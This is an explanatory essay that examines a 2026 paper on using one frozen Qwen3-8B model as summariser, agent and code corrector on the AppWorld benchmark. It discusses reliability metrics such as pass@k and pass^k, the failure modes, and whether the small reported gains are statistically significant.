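# One frozen language model as summariser, agent and corrector: does the structure make agents more reliable?

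## Frozen models, agents and the measures of success

A large language model is a program that continues text. How it does so depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. An agent is a language model in a loop with other software. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps. Many people who build agents cannot change the weights, either because training costs too much or because they only rent access to the model. They work with a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed during use. They can still change the scaffold, the program around the model, which determines what text goes in, when the model runs and what happens to the text that comes out.

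McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, tested one such scaffold, in which the same small model summarises its own history, acts as the agent and corrects the agent's code. They report that the scaffold roughly doubled the success rate. The importance of this result depends on what a scaffold can change in principle and on what people mean by "success rate", a term that causes more confusion than one would expect.

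### Weights, tokens and decoding

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule then picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ at any point. Because each token becomes input for the next, a small early difference can grow into a different plan. A setting called temperature usually controls the randomness. At 0 decoding is greedy, and higher values raise the chance of drawing unlikely tokens.

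Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it should always give the same one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but starting with 10²⁰, subtracting 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

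The other limit is the context window, the largest amount of text that the model can take in at once. McClendon and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They could use a window of 12,000 tokens at full precision and 32,768 with the weights rounded to four bits each. An agent that reads documentation, prints long lists and collects error messages can fill either window, and some of the text then has to be dropped.

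### The agent loop

The loop in its current form goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which steered a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, using only a few worked examples in the prompt. Each example was a human-written sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. An action does something outside the model, such as searching Wikipedia, and produces an observation. A thought only adds text to the context, such as a note on which sub-goal remains, and so influences what the model writes next.

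When Yao and colleagues removed only the thoughts from the examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 27.4% to 25.7% on a set of multi-step questions and from 60.9% to 58.9% on a fact-checking set. The results on interactive tasks were more striking. With only one or two examples in the prompt, the method beat systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. Yao and colleagues also noticed a failure peculiar to the method, in which the model sometimes got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions, as small agents still do.

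Many later agents act by writing code. The model writes a block of Python, an interpreter runs it, and the model receives the output or error message as execution feedback. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that take dozens of such turns before there is any signal of success or failure.

### Policy and scaffold

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action a after a history h, which records the instruction and all actions and responses so far. A model with weights θ has the policy π_θ(a | h), and "frozen" means that θ does not change.

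This notation hides a step. The model rarely receives the history itself. It receives some text that the scaffold has prepared from the history, and Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, keep the two apart with separate symbols. If f stands for whatever the scaffold does to the history, the rule that actually governs the agent is

π_eff(a | h) = π_θ(a | f(h)).

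This is the effective policy. The weights are fixed, but changing f changes the policy. A scaffold may also alter the action after the model outputs it, which adds a second function that the scaffold's designer can choose.

Suppose an agent has to add a song to a playlist. At step 2 it logged in to the music app and received an access token, a long string of characters that every later request must contain. If the scaffold passes all twenty steps to the model at step 20, the most likely continuation is a request with the token copied into it. If the scaffold saves space by passing only the last ten steps, the token is no longer in the input and the model cannot copy it. The most likely continuation is then a second login or, worse, an invented token, even though the model's weights are the same. The interpreter may still hold the token in a variable from an earlier block of code, but this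 does not help much because the variable's name is also missing from the input.

The scaffold can greatly affect how well even strong models perform. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested the same models with two scaffolds on tasks that require the agent to consult a simulated user. The model wrote code in one scaffold and used its built-in function-calling format in the other. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 48.6% of the tasks with code and 27.3% with function calls, and GPT-5.5 on 41.8% and 24.2%. On the tasks that combined several kinds of difficulty, however, DeepSeek v4 Pro did slightly better with function calls (18.6%) than with code (17.6%).

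The formula also suggests that, apart from any ordinary code it runs itself, a scaffold can only draw out behaviour that the fixed weights produce for some input. How much good behaviour a small model could produce with the right inputs is an empirical question that a benchmark can help answer.

### AppWorld

In 2024, Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published AppWorld, a simulated digital household with nine apps. *ProST* (2025) lists them as Amazon, Spotify, Venmo, Gmail, Todoist, SimpleNote, Splitwise, Phone and a file system. An agent operates the apps through 457 API endpoints. Each endpoint is a named operation that a program can request, such as searching for a product or paying a friend. The apps keep their state, so a purchase made at step 5 is still there at step 30.

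Each task comes from a scenario, a template with blanks. One example from Chen and colleagues is an instruction to buy a shirt on Amazon, with the colour and size left open. A program attached to the scenario fills in the blanks, prepares the databases and supplies the tests. It also contains a worked solution, which proves that the task can be done with the tools available.

The tests compare the databases before and after the agent's work, checking that every expected change took place and that no unexpected change did. An agent can therefore reach the goal by any route, but it fails if it buys a wrong shirt as well as the right one. The main measure, task goal completion, is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passes all the tests, so it gives no partial credit. A run with many failed requests counts the same as one with none if the final state is right.

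Scenario goal completion is a stricter measure that counts a scenario only if the agent completes every task made from it. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, used as a code agent, reached 85.3% task completion and 70.6% scenario completion on the original AppWorld tasks. McClendon and colleagues leave out scenario completion, explaining that small models score close to zero on it.

The benchmark has 750 tasks from 250 scenarios. According to *When Should Agents Think?* (2026), the original paper counts 105 training and 60 development tasks, though the released version contains only 90 and 57. The rest are for testing, with 417 in a harder set called test-challenge and 168 in test-normal, the most relevant set here. Min and colleagues divide test-normal into 57 easy, 48 medium and 63 hard tasks. Each task on test-normal is worth about 0.6 percentage points. McClendon and colleagues report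 that Qwen3-8B at full precision reached 5.4% without their scaffold, which is nine tasks, all easy.

For scale, they quote results from the original evaluation of 0.0% for Mistral 7B, 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder 33B and 48.8% for GPT-4o. That range is out of date, because by February 2026 Pu and colleagues had trained a 14-billion-parameter model that scored 86.9% on test-normal. Scores of five or ten per cent are very low compared with what other systems, including some fairly small ones, already achieve.

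### Four ways to count successes

The simplest measure is pass@1, the chance that a single run succeeds. One can estimate it from one run per task or from the average over k runs, which some papers call Avg@k. More runs make the estimate less noisy but do not change its expected value.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It became a standard measure for code generation after Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They point out that pass@k is equivalent to letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k attempts. A good test suite gives a programmer something like that oracle, but someone who asks an agent to send money to a friend has no such check, and the failed attempts may do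 harm.

For such cases Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, proposed pass^k: the chance that all k runs succeed. If a task gets n runs and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Take a task with two successes in four runs, and let k be 2. There are six ways to pick two of the four runs. One pick contains only failures and one only successes, so pass@2 comes to 5/6 and pass^2 to 1/6.

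Two agents can both average 50% but differ in consistency. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, while Agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy alone cannot distinguish such agents. They propose a measure of outcome consistency that can, calculated as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on each task.

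| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Average over 4 runs | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 93.75% |
| pass^4 | 50% | 6.25% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

Which agent is better depends on the use. If results can be checked reliably and failures do no harm, B is far more useful, because a failed task can be tried again. Without a check, A is better, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. Consistency alone does not make an agent good, since an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 for consistency.

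Real agents fall between A and B. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and on about 25% in all of eight runs. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, independently on each run, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of them. So the agent must have been more reliable on some tasks than on others. Min and colleagues ran a much stronger model, MiniMax-M3, twice on AppWorld's test-normal set with its full history. It averaged 85.7%, solving 77.4% of the tasks in both runs and 94.0% in at least one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into consistently solved, inconsistently solved and never solved, which here gives 130, 28 and 10 tasks. Because there were only two runs, the model presumably solved some of the 130 both times by luck.

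Confusing these measures leads to mistakes. McClendon and colleagues report a success rate of 5.4% for Qwen3-8B on AppWorld. They note that the developers of ReMe, a memory system for agents, tested the same model there without any memory and reported 32.85% for pass@4 and 14.97% for the average over four runs. They attribute the difference to the evaluation protocol, because several trials can inflate success rates. That explains the higher pass@4 but not the higher average, since an average over four runs is no higher, in expectation, than a single run under the same conditions. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the 95% interval around the 5.4% ends at 9.9%. Something else must differ between the two set-ups, perhaps the decoding, the prompt or the size of the context window, and it affects the result more than the scaffold that McClendon and colleagues were testing.

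Their own runs used greedy decoding and one attempt per task, so they measured pass@1 but not whether a success would recur. If greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, every agent would look like agent A.

Views differ on why a frozen model succeeds more often with such scaffolds. The cause may be the division of work into roles, or only the additional computation, which could equally be used for independent samples or a search over alternative steps. Those who favour training question why the weights should stay frozen if a small model can learn the skill itself.

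## How the three-role pipeline works

### The failure cascade

McClendon and colleagues designed their scaffold around the mistakes they saw Qwen3-8B make without it. They had GPT-4o sort the 163 failed tasks by main cause, and it attributed 46 to logins and credentials, 43 to reasoning or planning and 29 to wrong parameters in API calls. When they read the failed runs themselves, they concluded that many of these causes were stages of a single process.

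The failure starts when the model calls an API endpoint without first reading its documentation, as the prompt tells it to. It gets the name or type of a parameter wrong, and the call returns an error. The documentation would show the correct parameter, but the model usually keeps trying others instead. Each attempt adds code and an error message to the history. Eventually the access token from the first login drops out of the context window, so the model logs in again, which uses up more steps and more of the window. GPT-4o may then classify the run as a credentials failure, even though the original mistake was about a parameter.

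An agent can also recover from this kind of mistake. *Skill-SD* (2026) reproduces a run in which an agent had to export a Spotify library to a file and then close the account. The agent passed an access token to an endpoint that accepts only a song's ID, and received an error message listing the allowed parameters. It then printed the endpoint's documentation and corrected the call on the next step. Later it left out the username when logging in to the file system, and recovered in the same way. Each mistake added two steps, and the agent finished in thirteen.

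It is hard to tell how often Qwen3-8B goes through the whole cascade, because McClendon and colleagues do not count the runs that passed through every stage. GPT-4o classified only three failures as mainly caused by repetition and only one as mainly caused by context length. This does not refute the account, since a failure that involved the cascade can be classified under another cause. The paper also attributes the 163 failures to the full-precision model, which failed only 159 tasks. The same counts reappear later for the 4-bit version, which did fail 163. That version had a window almost three times as large, so it should have lost tokens less often.

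They are similarly unclear about which tasks they studied. They write that the failures came from AppWorld's training tasks but label the table test-normal, and the number fits only test-normal. If they used these runs to design the scaffold, they then tested it on the same tasks, which would inflate the result.

### The summariser

The summariser runs first in each step, but only if the history is longer than 24,000 characters or 6,000 tokens. The scaffold calls the model with instructions to summarise, keeps the first 26 messages and the last six word for word, and replaces everything in between with the summary.

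The instructions list what the summary must keep:

- access tokens and credentials
- the names of endpoints and the format of their responses
- errors and how the agent resolved them
- how far the agent has got through results that come in pages
- which parts of the task are complete.

The model must copy tokens and API outputs exactly. This can be hard, because a token in one of the examples in *AppWorld-UL* is more than 130 characters long, and one wrong character makes it useless. McClendon and colleagues describe no ordinary code that compares the copy with the original. The agent doesn't need the copy if the interpreter still holds the token in a variable and the summary keeps the variable's name.

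McClendon and colleagues do not explain why they keep the first 26 messages, but they may want to preserve the AppWorld prompt. In the version printed in *PEARL* (2026), 23 messages come before the agent's first action. Most of them form a worked example in which an assistant counts the playlists in a Spotify library, and the rest contain the rules and the actual task. Keeping 26 messages would preserve all of these, plus the agent's first action, its result and the second action.

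If the pipeline used a similar prompt, the summariser can shorten less of the history than the thresholds suggest. The worked example in *PEARL* prints the full documentation of two endpoints, and the summariser cannot shorten any of it. The summariser also has nothing to rewrite between the first 26 messages and the last six until the agent has taken five steps, though a few long outputs could push the history over the threshold sooner. In the *Skill-SD* run, the agent logged in with its second action. By this count, its login token would arrive in message 27, the first that the summariser may rewrite.

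### The agent and the corrector

The agent receives the shortened history and the latest output from AppWorld, and proposes one block of Python. The three-role pipeline first sends this code to the corrector, whereas a plain AppWorld scaffold, such as the one in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), runs it immediately.

The corrector receives the proposed code, the documentation for every endpoint the code mentions and, if the previous step failed, the output of that step. It does not receive the conversation, the summary or the user's task. It can check whether the code fits the documentation, but without the task it cannot judge whether the code is a sensible next step.

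Its instructions ask for an error type from a fixed list, evidence from the execution output, a short diagnosis and a patch, meaning a corrected version of the code. The patch has to obey four rules:

- It contains exactly one code block.
- The code runs directly in AppWorld.
- The code makes at least one API call.
- The argument names match the documentation exactly.

If the model is unsure of the fix, the patch should request the documentation it needs with `apis.api_docs.show_api_doc(...)`.

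The scaffold supplies the documentation because Qwen3-8B often fails to look it up, and this is meant to stop the cascade at its start. A language model also tends to continue the text it is given, and after five failed attempts in one style, the most likely continuation may well be a sixth. History isolation keeps those attempts out of the input, so the corrector has no such pattern to continue. McClendon and colleagues compare this to regularisation, which restricts a model so that it does not fit noise.

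Two details of the design seem awkward. The corrector reviews code that has not run yet, so any error message in its input came from the previous block. If the agent has already fixed that mistake, the message describes a problem that no longer exists. The rules also require a patch to contain an API call, even when the block only processes data the agent already has, for example by sorting a list of songs.

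### The effective policy

The summariser changes what the agent receives, and the corrector changes what the agent does. Both therefore change the effective policy, which one can write as a sum over all possible summaries and draft actions:

π_scaf(a′ | h) = Σ_s Σ_a π_θ(a′ | a, d, e) · π_θ(a | s, o) · π_θ(s | h)

The symbols have these meanings:

- h is the history.
- s is the shortened history, including the messages that the scaffold keeps word for word. Below the thresholds, s is simply h.
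- o is the latest observation, the text that AppWorld returned after the previous step.
- a is the agent's draft code.
- d is the documentation for the endpoints in a.
- e is the execution result of the previous step if that step failed, and is empty otherwise.
- a′ is the code that AppWorld finally runs.
- θ stands for the frozen weights, which are the same in all three factors.

The factors, from right to left, are the probability of a summary, of a draft given that summary, and of the final code given that draft. Different summaries and drafts can lead to the same final code, so the formula adds up the product of the factors over every pair of summary and draft. Each factor also depends on the instructions for its role, which the notation leaves out.

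McClendon and colleagues write the policy as a composition of functions instead of a sum. Their formula makes the corrector depend only on a and d, but their description of its input also includes e, the latest error message. This matters a little because e comes from the history, so the corrector is not quite isolated from it.

The experiments use greedy decoding, so the model produces only one summary, one draft and one final version, each with probability 1. The sum is more useful for thinking about what each role contributes.

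Suppose that the summary keeps the access token 90% of the time, and that the step fails without it. With the token, the agent's draft is right 40% of the time. The corrector repairs half of the wrong drafts but spoils 5% of the right ones. The final code is then right with probability

0.9 × (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.612,

compared with 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 without a corrector. These numbers are invented, but they show how a mediocre corrector can help a weak agent a great deal. With an agent whose drafts are right 95% of the time, the same corrector would lower the probability from 0.855 to about 0.835, because it would have few mistakes to repair and many correct drafts to spoil.

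### An invented task

In this illustrative run, a user asks which of the 23 playlists in a Spotify library contains the most songs. The run does not come from McClendon and colleagues' experiments, but the endpoint and its parameters match the documentation in *PEARL*.

The agent logs in and stores the access token in the variable `token`. It prints the long list of Spotify endpoints and reads the documentation for several that turn out not to help. After six steps the history passes 24,000 characters and the summariser runs. Its summary includes the full token and records that it is stored in `token`, that `show_playlist_library` returns playlists in pages, and that the agent has not counted any songs yet.

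The agent now drafts this code:

```python
playlists = apis.spotify.show_playlist_library(
    access_token=token, limit=50)
```

The endpoint has no parameter named `limit`. The right name is `page_limit`, and its maximum is 20. A plain agent would get an error here, and the cascade could begin. The corrector has the documentation in its input and writes a patch:

```python
playlists = apis.spotify.show_playlist_library(
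    access_token=token, page_limit=20)
print(len(playlists))
```

The corrector does not need the token itself, because it can copy the variable's name from the draft. AppWorld runs the patch and returns 20 playlists. The agent still has to request the next page, which contains the other three. The corrector's input does not show that the user's question concerns the whole library. If the agent stops here and the longest playlist is among the last three, the run ends with a wrong answer and no error message.

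Now suppose that the agent gets the page size right but forgets the token, even though the summary contains it:

```python
playlists = apis.spotify.show_playlist_library(page_limit=20)
```

According to the documentation, `access_token` is a required parameter. The corrector's input contains neither the token nor the name of the variable, yet the patch must run directly and match the documentation. A likely result is

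```python
playlists = apis.spotify.show_playlist_library(
    access_token="your_access_token", page_limit=20)
```

AppWorld rejects the request, and the agent may well respond by logging in again, although it already had a valid token. The rule for uncertain cases does not help much, because the documentation describes how to get a token by logging in but does not contain the token itself. The patch could fetch the password and log in before making the request, but this is a lot to expect of a small model whose instructions concern a single faulty call.

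McClendon and colleagues saw the corrector invent placeholders on the hardest tasks, where more depends on the results of earlier steps. They mention user IDs as well as tokens. An invented token causes an error, but an invented user ID might belong to someone, so a payment could go to the wrong person without any error.

### Where the roles come from

Using one model in several roles was already a familiar idea in 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had the same model write a draft, comment on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes this as assigning three roles to one model. In *Self-Refine*, the prompt for each revision contained all the earlier drafts and comments, so that the model would not repeat its mistakes. McClendon and colleagues instead hide the earlier attempts from the corrector,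 for the same reason. The settings differ, since Madaan and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on self-contained pieces of text or code, whereas an agent's history can contain dozens of failed calls.

Using a program's output to repair it goes back at least to *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The model writes a program, explains it in plain language, and uses the explanation and the result of running the program to find mistakes. Because the result comes from the code under review, it is much better evidence than the corrector has. But the paper's tasks were database queries and short functions, which can be run repeatedly without harm. Running an agent's payment code to test it sends the payment, which seems to me a good reason to review AppWorld code before running it.

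*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used written notes to improve an agent from one attempt to the next. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong, the environment resets, and the agent tries again with the note in its prompt. It usually keeps one to three notes. Shinn and colleagues treat the memory and the weights together as the policy, which is close to the idea of an effective policy. To deal with loops in a text-based household game, they had the agent give up and write a note if the same action had produced the same response for more than three cycles, or if it had taken more than 30 actions.

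The three-role pipeline gets only one attempt per task, so it must recover from mistakes within that attempt. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) adapts the method in *Reflexion* for this by adding a note to memory whenever an action scores zero. The memory holds up to three notes.

McClendon and colleagues cite *MemGPT* (2023) as a precursor to the summariser. MemGPT moves text in and out of the context window, an idea borrowed from the way operating systems move data between fast memory and disk. Text that leaves the window is stored and can return later. The summariser has no comparable store, so if it omits something, the agent can recover it only from a variable in the interpreter or by calling the API again.

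### Cost

A plain agent calls the model once per step. McClendon and colleagues say their pipeline uses at most three "forward passes" per step, by which they must mean three calls. A forward pass is normally one run through the network, which produces a single token, and a block of code contains many tokens. The summariser does not run while the history is short, so a step then takes at most two calls.

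In *Neural Agent Compiler* (2026), a plain ReAct agent using Gemma 4 31B, a model about four times the size of Qwen3-8B, made 8,668 calls on the 417 tasks of AppWorld's test-challenge set. It averaged about 21 calls and 155,000 tokens per task. With the same number of steps, the three-role pipeline would make up to 62 calls per task.

The number of tokens need not triple too. The corrector's input is fairly short, and the agent reads less after each summary, but the summariser has to read a long stretch of history. The number of steps may also rise or fall, since a good patch prevents several failed attempts and an invented placeholder causes new ones. McClendon and colleagues call the overhead modest but report neither token counts nor running times, so their claim is difficult to check.

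The number of calls is a poor guide to results. In *Neural Agent Compiler*, the ReAct agent solved 191 tasks, while a Reflexion-style agent with the same model solved 97 with only 1,548 calls. But the Reflexion-style agent used about 141,000 tokens per solved task, compared with 338,000 for the ReAct agent.

Using one model for all three roles saves memory. At full precision, eight billion weights of two bytes each take 16 GB, so a second model of that size would not fit on the 24 GB card. But the calls within a step have to run one after another, because the agent needs the summary and the corrector needs the agent's draft.

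## The case that structure repairs a small model's mechanical failures

McClendon and colleagues believe that small agents fail many tasks for mechanical reasons, such as losing an access token, getting an argument's name wrong or repeating a call that has already failed. They argue that the strongest models fail mainly when the reasoning is hard. A scaffold can keep a token in the input or put the right documentation next to a faulty call, but it can do little about hard reasoning. If they are right, a good scaffold can close part of the gap between small and large agents without training.

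*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument more generally. Much of what makes a routine task hard is the same every time, so a designer can deal with it once in the scaffold instead of leaving it to the model on every run.

### Why small models repeat failed calls

Loops are the clearest example of a failure that a scaffold may cause. Most scaffolds add a failed call and its error message to the history, on the assumption that the model will read the error and try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured what this does to six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. If C is the text before the failed call a, and o is the error message, the corrective gain is

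G(a) = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o).

A positive gain means the failure made the model less likely to repeat the call. The gain was negative for all six models, both on simulated tool calls and on program repair with real Python errors. It was about −1.03 per token, so the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8 (e^1.03). Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

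To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. Most of the effect remained, and Gumaan attributes 83% of it to the mere presence of the failed call in the text. An instruction not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and stopped exact repeats under greedy decoding. Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repeats, because the model received the same input as before and wrote the same call.

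These models are all much smaller than Qwen3-8B, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If the mechanism still applies, the summariser in the three-role pipeline may do more to reduce loops than the corrector, because it replaces old failed calls with descriptions, while the corrector leaves them in the agent's input. However, the last six messages, which contain the most recent failures, stay word for word.

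### The results on AppWorld

McClendon and colleagues report percentages, but the number of successes is so small that it is easier to think in tasks.

| Version and scaffold | Easy (57) | Medium (48) | Hard (63) | All (168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, plain agent | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 (5.4%) |
| Full precision, full pipeline | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 (8.9%) |
| 4-bit, plain agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 (3.0%) |
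| 4-bit, corrector only | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 (4.8%) |
| 4-bit, full pipeline | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 (5.9%) |

"Roughly doubled" is accurate for the 4-bit version but overstates the gain for the full-precision one, whose successes rose by two thirds. Nearly all the gain came from easy tasks, where the success rate rose from 15.8% to 26.3% at full precision and from 5.3% to 14.0% at 4 bits. McClendon and colleagues expected this, since a single correction is more likely to rescue a short task than a long one.

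In the 4-bit version, the corrector alone accounts for three of the five extra tasks, and adding the summariser brought the other two. McClendon and colleagues write that the summariser doubled performance on medium tasks, but this was an increase from one task to two. They also think the drop from 1.6% to 0% on hard tasks confirms that the corrector does harm when it lacks the history. The harm is plausible, given the invented placeholders they saw, but the drop is a single task.

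They also suggest that precision matters more than context for this model, because the full-precision version did better despite its smaller context window. The difference was four tasks without the scaffold and five with it. However, precision and window size changed together, and they acknowledge that separating their effects would take another experiment.

At full precision, the scaffold closed about 8% of the gap to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, though the paper's title promises to close the gap between small and large agents. Current models are much further ahead. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) lists a plain ReAct agent with GPT-5.4 at 91.9% on the same test set, on a measure that gives credit for completed sub-goals.

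### Could the gain be chance?

A simple test for a gain of this kind treats the two runs as if they used separate sets of tasks. With success rates p₁ and p₂, a pooled rate p and n tasks in each run, it calculates

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p) / n).

At full precision, p₁ is 9/168, p₂ is 15/168 and p is 24/336, which gives a z of 1.27. If the scaffold had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 20% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually want it to be below 5%. For the 4-bit version, z is 1.32 and the p-value is 19%.

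McClendon and colleagues give a confidence interval for each success rate. They concede that their lead over DeepSeek-Coder 33B, 15 tasks to 12, is not statistically significant, but they do not discuss whether the gains from the scaffold are statistically significant.

Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired test would be more sensitive. It would use only the tasks on which the agents' results differed, to check whether one agent did better on more of them than chance would explain. The paper does not give the results for each task that this test requires, but the totals limit what those results could show.

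At full precision, the pipeline at best kept all nine of the plain agent's successes and added six. If gains and losses were equally likely, all six changes would go the same way with probability 2/64, or 0.03, so the gain would be significant. If the pipeline instead lost one of the nine and gained seven others, the p-value would be 0.07. The 4-bit pipeline must have lost at least one task, because the plain agent solved a hard task and the pipeline solved no hard tasks. At best it gained six tasks and lost one, which gives a p-value of 0.125, so the 4-bit gain cannot be significant at the usual level.

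Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* publishes whether each of eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard, including DeepSeek-Coder 33B, passed each task. A paired test needs these per-task results. If McClendon and colleagues published theirs too, anyone could check both their main gains and the comparison with DeepSeek-Coder 33B.

The scaffold increased successes in both versions, which is some evidence that it helps. Combined, the two versions had 14 successes in 336 attempts without the scaffold and 25 in 336 with it, with a p-value of about 0.07. That p-value is somewhat too low, because the calculation counts every task twice and ignores the fact that AppWorld makes three similar tasks from each scenario. The scaffold probably helps on easy tasks, but the true gain could range from almost nothing to considerably more than six tasks.

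### Which failures went away

The causes of failure are more informative than the totals, because a scaffold that works as intended should reduce the mistakes it targets. GPT-4o classified the failures of the 4-bit version with and without the pipeline.

| Main cause of failure | Plain agent | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and credentials | 46 | 43 |
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 |
| Wrong parameters | 29 | 15 |
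| Missing call or wrong endpoint name | 13 | 17 |
| Repetition | 3 | 2 |
| Incomplete paging | 2 | 4 |
| Formatting | 2 | 2 |
| Context length | 1 | 0 |
| Runtime error in the tools | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 24 | 19 |
| All failures | 163 | 158 |

Parameter failures fell by almost half, with a p-value of about 0.02 on the same simple test. This is the paper's best evidence that structure repairs mechanical failures, since these are the mistakes the corrector is best equipped to fix.

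Credential failures, the largest category, hardly changed. They fell from 13 to 8 on easy tasks and from 22 to 20 on hard ones, but rose from 11 to 15 on medium ones. This fits poorly with the cascade theory, in which failed calls push the access token out of the context window. With half as many parameter failures and a summariser instructed to keep tokens, credential failures should have fallen much further. McClendon and colleagues also built a separate credential manager but abandoned it because it brought no net improvement, though they say they lacked the computing budget to tune it properly.

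They also write that the disappearance of context-length failures validates the summariser and that the decline in repetition confirms the value of history isolation, but each claim rests on a difference of only one run.

Reasoning failures rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues call this unmasking, meaning that once the scaffold removes the mechanical obstacles, the agent gets further into the task and then fails because it cannot plan. That may well be right, but it weakens their case. There were 14 fewer parameter failures but only five more successes, so most of the runs that avoided a parameter failure probably failed for some other reason.

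The corrector could also have caused some of the new reasoning failures, because it rewrites code without access to the user's request. Reading both runs of each task side by side would help distinguish this from unmasking. It would also check GPT-4o's classifications, which no human verified.

The breakdown by difficulty is further evidence that the 163 baseline failures came from the 4-bit agent, not the full-precision one. The failures include 62 of the 63 hard tasks, so one hard task was solved, and only the 4-bit agent solved any. The paper therefore seems to contain no failure analysis for the full-precision model, which produced the headline result of 8.9%.

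### The missing comparisons

McClendon and colleagues tested the corrector without the summariser, but never the summariser without the corrector, and they ran that test only on the 4-bit version. The two extra tasks completed with the summariser may therefore depend on the corrector. Nobody knows how much either role contributes at full precision, where the context window is much smaller and a summary should matter more.

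A more serious gap is the lack of a control for documentation, which the corrector receives automatically but the plain agent has to request. The obvious control would add the same documentation to the agent's input on the next step and leave out the corrector. If that agent also solved 15 tasks, the gain would come from a lookup that ordinary code can perform, and the corrector would be unnecessary.

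It is also unclear whether a second call revises a draft or ignores it and solves the problem again. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) separates these effects and finds that on programming tasks the second call mostly behaves like repair. A draft with valid syntax but no algorithm could still help the second model by giving it a structure to complete. A weak draft could do harm, because the model kept the draft's fragile parsing code instead of starting again.

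On AppWorld, the corrector never receives the task, so it can hardly be solving the task again. Its contribution must come from repair, which supports the structural view. But without the task, the corrector also seems likely to keep a bad approach and fix only its details. That fits the results, where parameter failures fell but few more tasks succeeded.

The experiment also has no baseline with equal computation, such as a plain agent with three times the budget.

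### The disputed baseline

The plain agent's score of 5.4% may be due more to the set-up than to Qwen3-8B. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who developed ReMe, report 14.97% for the plain model in *Remember Me, Refine Me*. They ran it four times on each of the same 168 tasks and repeated this procedure three times, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points. Their plain agent solved about 25 tasks per run, while McClendon and colleagues' agent solved nine, and 15 with the full pipeline.

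Since the number of trials cannot explain this difference, the settings probably do.

Cao and colleagues almost certainly used a different decoding method from McClendon and colleagues, who used greedy decoding. In Cao and colleagues' runs, the chance of at least one success in four was 32.85%, more than twice the average success rate, so the runs must have varied a great deal. They do not state a temperature for the evaluation, but greedy decoding would normally produce much more similar runs. The makers of Qwen3 recommend a temperature of 0.6 rather than greedy decoding, according to the model page for Team-ACE's *EnvACE-Qwen3-8B*, which was trained from Qwen3-8B. Greedy decoding could plausibly make loops worse, because it removes the chance that random sampling will break them.

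Another possible explanation is Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before its answer. Cao and colleagues turned it off for AppWorld. McClendon and colleagues do not mention it, but they limited each output to 3,000 tokens, and long reasoning could use up that limit before the model wrote any code. However, GPT-4o attributed only two of the 163 failures to formatting or a faulty code block, which weakens this explanation.

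Window size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the 4-bit version had a window almost three times as large and did worse. The prompts are harder to compare because McClendon and colleagues used a simplified ReAct agent from AppWorld's own code, while Cao and colleagues print the prompts for building memories but not the agent's. Cao and colleagues allowed up to 30 steps per task, but McClendon and colleagues do not give their limit.

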